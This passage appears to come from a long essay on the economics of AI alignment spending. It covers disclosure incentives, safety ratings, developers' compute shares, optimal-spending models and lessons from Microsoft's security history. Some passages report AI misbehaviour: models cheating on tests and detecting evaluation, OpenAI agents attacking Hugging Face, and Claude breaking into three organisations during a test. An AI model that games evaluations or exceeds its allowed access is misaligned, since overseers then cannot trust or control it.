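BBBOnLine examined applicants for its seal in more detail and did better. Only three of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, though that is too few sites to be sure the seal helped. It had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped accepting applicants. Slow, expensive reviews are more practical for AI because only a few companies train the most advanced models. The reviewers would still need income that did not depend on pleasing those companies.

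### What buyers can infer from silence

In theory, buyers might not need a certifier. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how competition could force sellers to reveal their quality. The best seller publishes its results to stand out. Buyers then assume that sellers that haven't published are worse, so the second-best seller publishes too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing.

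This process stops early if a silent seller might simply not know. Suppose the expected harm from an AI model is somewhere between $0 and $100 per customer, with every amount equally likely. Some developers have tested their models and can prove what they found, but buyers can't tell whether a silent developer has run the test. If q is the share of developers that have tested, buyers should expect harm of T from a silent one, where

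qT²/200 − T + 50 = 0

A developer that has tested its model publishes any result below T and hides any result above it.

| Developers that have tested | Harm buyers should expect from a silent developer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $51 |
| 50% | $59 |
| 90% | $76 |
| 100% | $100 |

If half of the developers have tested their models, one that discovers $95 of harm can keep quiet. Buyers will treat its model as if the harm were $59, because they cannot tell whether the developer tested.

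Real buyers may be even more trusting. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. People playing sellers disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and people playing buyers were not suspicious enough when sellers disclosed nothing.

A law could require developers to publish whatever they find, but then some might choose not to look. When half have tested in the example, a test is worth about $17 per customer to a developer that can hide a bad result. If the developer must publish every result, the test is as likely to hurt its sales as to help them, and on average the developer gains nothing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a fuller model, in which testing keeps some value under mandatory disclosure,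 but less than when firms can stay silent, and either rule can be better for society. In an earlier model, from *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), mandatory disclosure by sellers is better, because sellers who can hide bad results have too much reason to pay for information.

A regulator could require firms to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be better than voluntary disclosure if a regulator could perfectly control how much firms test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. The problem is worse for alignment, because researchers still disagree about which tests are worth running.

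Sellers who choose their own tests may choose easy ones. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who at first knows no more about the product than buyers do, and who picks a test in private. Such sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy, because a pass only has to make the product look better than one whose seller reports no result. Buyers would learn more if tests had to meet a minimum standard. A seller who already has good news about the product, however, may choose a harder test to prove it.

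### When the developer does not know either

The maker of an internet-connected camera knows whether it ships every camera with the same password. Anderson and Moore pointed out that software vendors are often unaware of other flaws in their products. Vendors can, however, hire people to find many of them. An AI developer may run every test it has and still not know how its model will behave in use. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

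The lemons argument assumes that sellers know the quality of what they are selling. In Anderson's used-car example, the owners of good cars worth $3,000 refuse the average price of $2,000 because they know their cars are good. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, every car would sell for $2,000, and no good cars would leave the market.

But nobody would have much reason to improve a car either. Suppose a $400 overhaul would raise a car's chance of being good from 50 to 80 percent, adding $600 to its expected value. If buyers can see that the owner has done the work, they will pay $2,600 and the owner gains $200. If they can't, the price stays at $2,000 and the owner has no financial reason to do the overhaul. Alignment could be underfunded for the same reason even if no developer is hiding anything, a problem closer to moral hazard than to a lemons market.

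To reward alignment under these conditions, buyers would have to observe a developer's alignment work, such as how many people it assigns and how long it delays a release. They would also need some reason to think the work helps, because otherwise a developer could win customers with a large safety team that achieved little.

A guarantee avoids much of this difficulty. If the developer agrees to cover its customers' losses, it benefits from alignment work even when customers can't see that work. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar result for strict liability, under which customers don't need to know the risk because the firm will compensate them. But a developer that can't estimate the risk may refuse to offer a guarantee or charge the wrong price for one, and a guarantee to customers doesn't compensate anyone else the model harms.

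The developer's ignorance may also be temporary. If tests improve, the developer will usually be the first to see a bad result, and the original lemons problem will return. Outsiders can catch up after release if they have the same tools. For example, anyone can use Petri to audit a model they can access, but not to audit models the developer keeps internal or to learn what happened during training.

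### What AI buyers can consult in 2026

Most buyers start with what the developer publishes, including system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and known limits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two years are hard to compare because the 2025 index used new criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Developers who published risk tests often gave few details of their methods and made little use of outside evaluators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than on incentives across the industry. If customers strongly rewarded openness, more of the industry would probably move the same way.

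Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps, but they depend on developers for access. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and many share a connection that limits how many questions they can ask. Chan says they have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary. This gives them a reason to avoid offending developers, similar to the one TRUSTe had when it depended on its members' fees.

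Buyers can compare companies using the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering areas such as risk assessment, governance and whistleblower protection. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it could not independently verify what the companies said.

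A customer can learn little from the grades about how often a particular model will misbehave. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs. Mistral complained that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since customers can then add their own safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A skeptical buyer may discount the grades for this reason, though it doesn't make them wrong.

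A large customer can go further and use its contract to require an independent audit or prompt reports of failures. It may also demand fewer restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The dispute shows that refusing a customer can be expensive, but it is poor evidence of how much customers value reliable behaviour, because it was about what the customer could do with the model.

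Accurate information helps only if buyers understand it. In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model two companies that can each offer a more reliable but slower AI system. Suppose the extra reliability is worth $30 to each customer, the delay costs each customer $5, and the better system costs $6 more per customer to run. The net gain is $19 per customer. But customers who don't understand the safety certificate notice only the delay, so the average customer values the improvement at $30 times the share who understand, minus $5. The company can gain only if this exceeds $6, so at least 37 percent of customers must understand the certificate. The threshold is higher once the company also pays for development and certification.

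Below the threshold, both companies may sell the less reliable system even though customers would be better off with a choice. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Businesses with their own AI experts are more likely than households to avoid it. Liability can also help, because it raises the cost of selling the worse system whether or not customers understand the difference.

### Whether information moves money

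Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standard disclosures would let markets do much of the work of regulation. Insurers could charge careful developers less, auditors could check their claims, large customers could set conditions, and investors could avoid risky companies. All of them need comparable information. An investor, for instance, might value a project at

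E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. Suppose λ is 1 and two AI companies each expect to earn $10 million, with a σ of $2 million at one and $7 million at the other. The first is worth $8 million to the investor and the second only $3 million. An investor who can't tell them apart has no reason to favour the safer one.

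Tomei and colleagues offer some evidence that buyers care. They report that businesses see uncertainty about AI's risks as a major obstacle to adopting the technology, and that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover certain losses) to keep up sales. They also cite Zoom, which hired outside security auditors and extended its encryption after criticism during the pandemic, and BP, whose market value fell by $105 billion, or 55 percent, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

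Both companies acted after a problem had become public. BP's investors could also see that it would have to pay for the damage, and cleaning up and settling the lawsuits eventually cost it $65 billion. These cases are better evidence that markets punish visible failures than that they reward companies for preventing them. The formula's expected return also leaves out harm to others unless someone makes the company pay for it. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

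Public ratings have had mixed results in other industries. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards for hospitals and doctors also influenced patients' choices, but gave providers a reason to avoid difficult cases. AI developers could similarly respond to safety scores by training their models to do well on the audit.

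There is little direct evidence that safety information has affected purchases of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026) publishes its Index to put reputational pressure on companies, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the Index was already affecting internal discussions. His evidence was that more than half of the companies had answered the institute's survey, whereas almost none were interested at first. But answering a survey takes little effort, and over the same period the four highest-graded companies weakened or dropped their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

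### A trial with real customers

Sales figures alone won't show whether buyers choose models for their alignment, because the three companies with the best safety grades also sell the most capable models. A cloud service that sells several developers' models could run a better test by showing independent alignment scores to a random half of its business customers, then comparing what the two groups buy and how much they pay. If the scores made no difference, buyers would be giving developers little reason to pay for alignment. If customers moved to the better-scoring models, the next step would be to measure whether developers responded by spending more on alignment.

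The trial would be useful only if the scores predicted how models behave after customers buy them. Evaluators could check this by comparing each model's score with the rate of failures its customers later report, including harm to third parties. Developers could also register their safety tests before running them. If a result was missing, outsiders could then tell whether the developer had never run the test or had withheld the result.

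## What developers spend on alignment, and how that compares with the optimum

If weak liability and poorly informed buyers hold back alignment spending, developers' budgets should show it. The most precise public figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power in its AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. We can't tell whether that share is far too low or about right without knowing what it costs and how much harm the next dollar would prevent.

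### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic released the estimate on 17 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks computing power partly because it is one of the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify.

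The figure is rough. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for a single week, and one large training run could change the share a good deal. Safety also covers more than alignment, since it can include work to stop people from misusing a model. But safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so Anthropic warns against treating the share as a measure of its total effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

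Anthropic's share-offering documents allow a guess at what the 6 percent costs. Gan reports that the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of the year. If all the rest went to research, 6 percent of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the rest also covers free users and Anthropic's own use of its models.

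Salaries and delays would add to the cost of safety computing. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). If delaying a model by a month cost the company a tenth of that month's revenue, it would lose about $270 million, more than the estimated cost of safety computing for a quarter.

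When a critic asked whether Anthropic still put safety first, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed steps that he called commercially costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list, which includes delaying the model Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Most of the steps concern misuse or public policy, so the list is better evidence of what Anthropic will give up for safety in general than of what it will give up for alignment.

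### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Outsiders have to estimate even how other developers divide their computing between research and customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes its method for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but its categories do not separate safety from other research. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates cannot show whether 6 percent for safety is typical.

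In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the new team with Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20 percent.

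The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured in 2023, not of what it would have later. If the company's computing power had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock, running for all four years, would have been less than 4 percent of the computing power OpenAI used in that time. If it had doubled every six months, as Anthropic's spending recently did, the share would have been less than 0.5 percent.

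The episode is good evidence that a developer may cut alignment work when it could use the same chips to train or run a product. Breaking the promise did OpenAI little harm at the time, because nobody outside the company could measure how much computing power the team had received. Eight American states cited the unfulfilled pledge in their lawsuits more than two years later.

### What Anthropic told investors

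In October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warns that harm to other people could be expensive for the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The law asks for this imbalance, because a registration statement exists to inform people about their investment. The filing is therefore a much better source on private losses than on external ones.

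The filing is less specific about what safety costs. Gan reports that Anthropic says it has delayed releases and initially limited who could use new models, so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. The company manages its computing power as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so its ordinary accounts probably don't have a line for safety.

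In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company selling shares has a reason to sound like a normal business, so the filing may understate what Anthropic would give up for safety. But the description may become more accurate once Anthropic has shareholders who bought on those terms.

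### Money from outside the companies

Philanthropists and governments can pay for research that developers neglect. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000.) Anthropic's safety computing alone may now cost several times that, so either the estimate leaves out developers' own work or the industry was much smaller in 2024.

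Funders added to the total in 2025. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and the British government's AI Security Institute and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Such grants can support academics and small research groups, but the two funds together would cover about one day of Anthropic's computing costs.

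Amodei's list of costly steps includes Anthropic's recent contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 percent of the whole company, the contribution was worth about $90 billion when trading began in November. Even a small part of that sum would exceed all earlier grants for alignment, though the fund may spend most of it on other things.

### Why security budgets make a poor yardstick

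Security took about 11 percent of corporate IT budgets in 2025, according to an annual survey of security chiefs by IANS Research and Artico Search. That is higher than the 6 percent of research computing that Anthropic spent on AI safety, but the two figures are not directly comparable. An IT budget pays for the systems a company runs on, while Anthropic's research computing is used to invent its product. The security figure also includes salaries, which Anthropic's figure leaves out.

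The order can reverse if we compare shares of revenue instead. Safety computing at $240 million a quarter would be about 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A company that spends 5 percent of its revenue on IT and 11 percent of its IT budget on security spends 0.55 percent of its revenue on security.

Security and alignment budgets would not be comparable even with the same denominator. Security spending mostly protects the company that pays for it, while much alignment work protects other people. If security is also underfunded, an alignment budget that matched it could still be too low.

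### What it is worth paying to avoid extinction

The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate the right amount directly in a 2025 working paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival. Jones starts from a number that American agencies already use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which is about $10 million for each life saved. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth

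0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of American GDP per head. As a comparison, Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

Jones's full model allows for the possibility that spending does not work very well. It still justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year under most of the assumptions he tries, even if people care nothing about future generations. Impatient_Longtermist gives the range as 1 to 8 percent. With a GDP of $29 trillion, that is $290 billion to $2.3 trillion a year for the United States alone. (The post puts the upper end at $1.5 trillion, which would be about 5 percent.)

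The optimum depends heavily on how much risk the spending removes. The table shows a simplified calculation for 340 million people facing a 1 percent risk over 20 years.

| Part of the risk that spending removes | Most it is worth paying per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1.7 trillion | 5.9% |
| One tenth | $170 billion | 0.59% |
| One hundredth | $17 billion | 0.06% |
| One thousandth | $1.7 billion | 0.006% |

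These are upper limits on the value of a whole programme, so the best budget is smaller. The limits scale with the risk, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.01 percent would divide every amount by 100. They also cover every way AI could kill people, including terrorism, so alignment would get only part of the money.

Current spending could still be close to the limit in the bottom row. But someone who accepts the 1 percent risk estimate can consider current spending high enough only if they think another $1.7 billion a year would remove less than a thousandth of that risk. That could be true if nobody knows how to spend the money usefully, but it is a very pessimistic view of alignment research.

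A commenter on the post objected that some charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times cheaper than Jones's $10 million. This is a good reason for a donor to hesitate, but a weaker objection to public spending. American agencies already accept costs of around $10 million per life for other safety rules, so it would be inconsistent for them to demand a lower cost from AI safety.

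### Moving computing power into safety

Jones asks how much money to spend, while Gan asks where a developer should get more computing power for safety and how much it would help. Gan models one regulated developer that starts out using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. As in Gan's model of racing developers, AI surpasses human scientists within 18 months, with a 75 percent chance along the way of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI.

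Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. At every later moment, the danger is multiplied by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S cuts it in half. The speed at which S grows is proportional to

½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety. The first half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a developer also learns by studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

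In the main case, the extra safety work means customers receive 11.5 percent less in AI services over the 18 months than they otherwise would, a loss of about two months' worth. If the developer keeps safety at a constant 14.8 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. The best plan does more of the work early, starting with more than a third of computing power on safety and returning to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to the final capability level. Early work is better because the knowledge gained reduces all the danger still to come, and customers lose less while the models are weaker.

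| Chance of catastrophe with 5 percent in safety | Chance with the early safety plan |
|---|---|
| 75% | 51% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

Someone who thinks the risk is lower than 75 percent can still find that the plan removes nearly half of it. The risk falls further, from 75 percent to 21 percent, if customers give up six times as much and the developer also slows its capability research.

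Gan treats the customers' sacrifice as a policy choice and does not calculate whether it is worthwhile. Jones's value of $10 million per life gives a rough answer. Suppose AI services are worth $10,000 a year to the average American, an invented and generous figure. Two months of them are worth about $1,750, which is what people would pay to avoid a 0.0175 percent chance of death. If losing control of AI killed everyone, the plan in the table's last row would reduce the chance of death by 2.4 percentage points, more than 130 times the reduction needed to justify the sacrifice. Even if extra safety work were only about a hundredth as effective as Gan assumes, the sacrifice would still be worthwhile.

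### Who should give up the chips

Each percentage point of computing power taken from capability research extends the 18 months by about three days. This gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, and so reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking the same point from customers. But it also leaves people exposed for longer at each level and makes them wait longer for the most capable models.

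Where the computing power for alignment should come from depends on what happens to the research chips once the research is finished. In Gan's main case, it should come from customers' share if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power afterward, because any delay in finishing the research would keep them from a large benefit. If they can use less than that, some should also come from capability research's share.

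The best source of computing power for extra safety work also depends on how that power is now split between research and customers. When research takes more than 64 percent, slowing it a little causes so little delay that the power should come from research, however much customers can use later. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. The 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share may be below the cutoff. The conclusion also depends on how quickly extra AI services lose their value to customers, which nobody has measured well.

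### Whether more money buys more alignment

The AI Futures Project judged that much more careful development would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match, without measuring it. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore depends on that judgment being right and isn't evidence that safety research is productive.

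Alignment research may not be limited by a lack of computing power. Anthropic says that safety research needs less of it than model training, and some of the most effective fixes in 2025 were simple additions to training data. Experienced researchers may be scarcer than chips, and if so, a larger budget would at first mostly raise salaries. In Gan's model, if nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, slowing capability research becomes the better way to improve safety, regardless of what customers can use later.

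Leike's experience at OpenAI points the other way, since his team asked for more chips and did not get them. Any research team's head would want more resources, so this is only modest evidence that the extra work would have been valuable. But it suggests that at least one leading developer had alignment projects that it was unwilling to give more chips.

Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches its final level of capability, perhaps because an AI still under human control helps to align its successors. This amounts to assuming that alignment is eventually solved. A burst of early spending is a poor remedy if the danger has to be managed indefinitely. In a version of the model where the danger continues, the best fixed plan at the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

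### Telling safety work from capability work

When Anthropic stops a model from cheating on programming tests, it makes the model both better aligned and more useful. Whether the computing power used for that work counts as safety spending depends on who is classifying it and for what purpose.

A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to count work that improves both alignment and capabilities as alignment spending, but researchers who want to limit the speed of AI development would not. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish regular, audited reports on how they use their computing power, and they count anything that improves capabilities at all as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think an exact division is not feasible. They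 also prefer to err toward counting work as capability work, because a company could otherwise evade a limit by renaming its projects.

Suppose 3 percent of a developer's research computing is purely for safety and another 5 percent improves both safety and capability. The developer could report 8 percent for safety, while a strict auditor would report 3 percent. The strict figure is useful for enforcing a limit on capability research, but it would understate alignment investment, especially at developers whose alignment work also helps customers.

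The overlap between safety and capability work affects the results as well as how spending is counted. Gan tested 13 assumptions about how safety research works, and modelled a regulator that had to choose fixed shares of computing power before learning which one was true. In the ten cases where safety work did not also improve capability, the regulator's choice came within 0.3 percentage points of the best fixed shares considered. In the cases where it did, the regulator could miss by almost 6 points at the main level of sacrifice. In this exercise, learning whether safety work also advances capability was more useful than learning whether its productivity was weak.

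The overlap also weakens Jones's case for a very large budget. If half of a "safety" budget made AI more capable sooner, some of the money would increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

### Data that would settle the question

Researchers first need comparable figures from several developers over several years. A useful report would list pure safety work, pure capability work and work that serves both separately, so that readers could draw the boundary between safety and capability work themselves. It would also include salaries and an estimate of the revenue lost to delays. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classifies as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels are accurate.

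Auditing would help only up to a point. Dean and Larsen think strong measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, an audit would be accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability research, but the error would be as large as the safety share Anthropic reported.

Competition also limits what auditors can publish. METR, a testing organisation, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk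 teams have. These evaluators could check a spending figure without publishing the details behind it.

Even perfect accounts would show only what developers spend. To find the optimum, a developer also needs to know what the next dollar would achieve, which it could estimate with small experiments. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that people review about 50 of them. Staff could read a random 1,000 of the rest. If they found two serious problems, they could expect about 200 in all 100,000 records. If each record cost $50 to review, reading them all would cost $5 million a week, or $25,000 for each problem found. The company could compare that with the harm such a problem would do to everyone, including people who are not its customers.

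A similar test would work for research. A developer could rank the alignment projects it had rejected for lack of computing power, fund a randomly chosen half of the best ones, and have outside auditors compare the results on tests the researchers had not seen. If the extra projects produced nothing useful, the developer's budget might already be close to the optimum. If they regularly found or fixed serious faults at a cost well below the harm those faults would cause, the developer would be underinvesting, whatever percentage it reported.

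## Whether incidents and cheaper safety work close the gap

A developer that spends too little on alignment this year may spend enough next year, either because a serious incident leads it to raise its budget or because AI makes safety work so cheap that a small budget is enough. The shortfall is chronic only if neither of these closes it.

### Why a firm may wait for a breach

Firms often put off security spending until something goes wrong. The retailer Target discovered a major breach in December 2013, then sped up a plan to spend about $100 million on chip cards and card readers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that such delay can be rational. A firm that can postpone an investment has what economists call a real option, which is valuable when the firm will soon know more and could not recover the money if it invested now.

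Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) repeat the 2003 example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. A company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for $1 million, with no refunds. They would save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal chances. After one month the company will know which amount, and it can still hire them for the remaining eleven months at the same price.

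| Monthly savings | Net gain from hiring now | Net gain from waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1.4 million | $1.2 million |
| $40,000 | −$520,000 | $0, because the company doesn't hire |
| Average | $440,000 | $600,000 |

Waiting costs the company a month of protection, but it avoids wasting money on a small threat. On average it comes out $160,000 ahead.

Hiring the consultants now can be better than waiting once we count losses to people outside the company. Suppose the consultants would save other people as much as they save the company. Hiring now is then worth $1.88 million to everyone combined, and waiting is worth $1.7 million. The company still waits, because it ignores the harm to others in the first month. If a new threat appears every year, the company could hire too late for everyone else every year, even though waiting is best for the company each time.

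Waiting also makes less sense when the first month could bring a disaster. A 1 percent chance of losing $20 million that month would cost the company $200,000 on average, more than it gains by waiting.

Better information can shorten the wait. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues suppose that the company joins a group of firms that share details of their breaches, which lets it predict its savings with 85 percent accuracy. If it predicts high savings, it does best to hire the consultants at once, for an average gain of $646,000. The prediction has to be right at least 72 percent of the time to be worth acting on.

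However, a firm may learn little from a year with few security incidents. Gordon (2007) told Congress in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* that the better a firm's security is, the fewer losses it sees, so managers have trouble telling whether their security spending worked or was wasted. He added that most executives would rather raise revenue than cut costs, which puts security at a disadvantage before anyone estimates its benefits.

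### Microsoft's change of course in 2002

In 2001, the computer worms Code Red and Nimda attacked Microsoft's products. Michael Howard, a security engineer there, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to reconsider using its web server. Late that year, an embarrassing flaw in Windows came to light. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, traces the company's new security programme to one executive's reaction to that flaw. In January 2002, Bill Gates wrote to every employee that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security.

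More than 8,500 engineers stopped their normal work to search Windows for flaws. Gates had expected the search to take 30 days. It took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. That was roughly a third of 1 percent of Microsoft's revenue that year, which was about $28 billion. The delays may have cost more. Howard told Network World that the company had held back products such as Windows Server 2003 for nine months because of security issues.

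The new products had fewer known flaws. Microsoft counted 40 critical or important security bulletins in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server and 9 in the same period for Windows Server 2003. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a smaller percentage drop, from 62 bulletins to 24. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reports that the new version of the web server had needed only one bulletin in two years.

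Bulletins are an imperfect measure because they leave out flaws that nobody has found or that Microsoft has not announced. Lipner and Howard, who worked for Microsoft, said it was too early to make conclusive claims. Customers also kept using the older products. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that total bulletins rose from 60 in 2001 to 72 in 2002, though no worm that year matched those of 2001. Ten days after the article appeared, the Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of database servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

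Microsoft kept its new security practices after the emergency. It made security training an annual requirement and had a separate team review important products before release. Lipner and Howard say that the benefits to Microsoft, such as fewer patches and happier customers, outweighed the costs. If they are right, Microsoft had been spending less on security than its own interests justified, and the worms led it to correct that misjudgment. A misjudgment is easier to correct than an externality, because nobody has to make the firm pay for harm to third parties.

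Two decades later, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away" from Gates's instructions. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials. The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not finished building an automatic system, so the old key still worked in 2023. GeekWire reported that the breach affected more than 500 people and 22 organisations.

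The board found that Microsoft's culture gave low priority to security investment. Other large cloud companies strengthened their identity systems in response to attacks in 2009. Google, for example, automated the replacement of its keys where it could. Those changes lasted, but Microsoft did not change enough after the same warning.

Microsoft's 2002 reforms were mainly about how it wrote software, while the 2023 failure was in how it ran its cloud services. The reforms may have lasted in the part of the business they were designed for, but the risks changed and Microsoft did not adjust its spending to match until after another breach.

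### From the July incidents to the November delay

AI developers had a comparable shock in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but the test environment, which another company ran, was online.

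Later that month, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

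A company gives up very little by endorsing a letter. In the same week, Anthropic launched a new model and OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80 percent. When one AI researcher wrote that he would probably press a button to slow everyone down together, Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, replied that each lab already had a button that would slow the others down somewhat.

Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in a September essay, as Lotz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining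 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the relevant passage.

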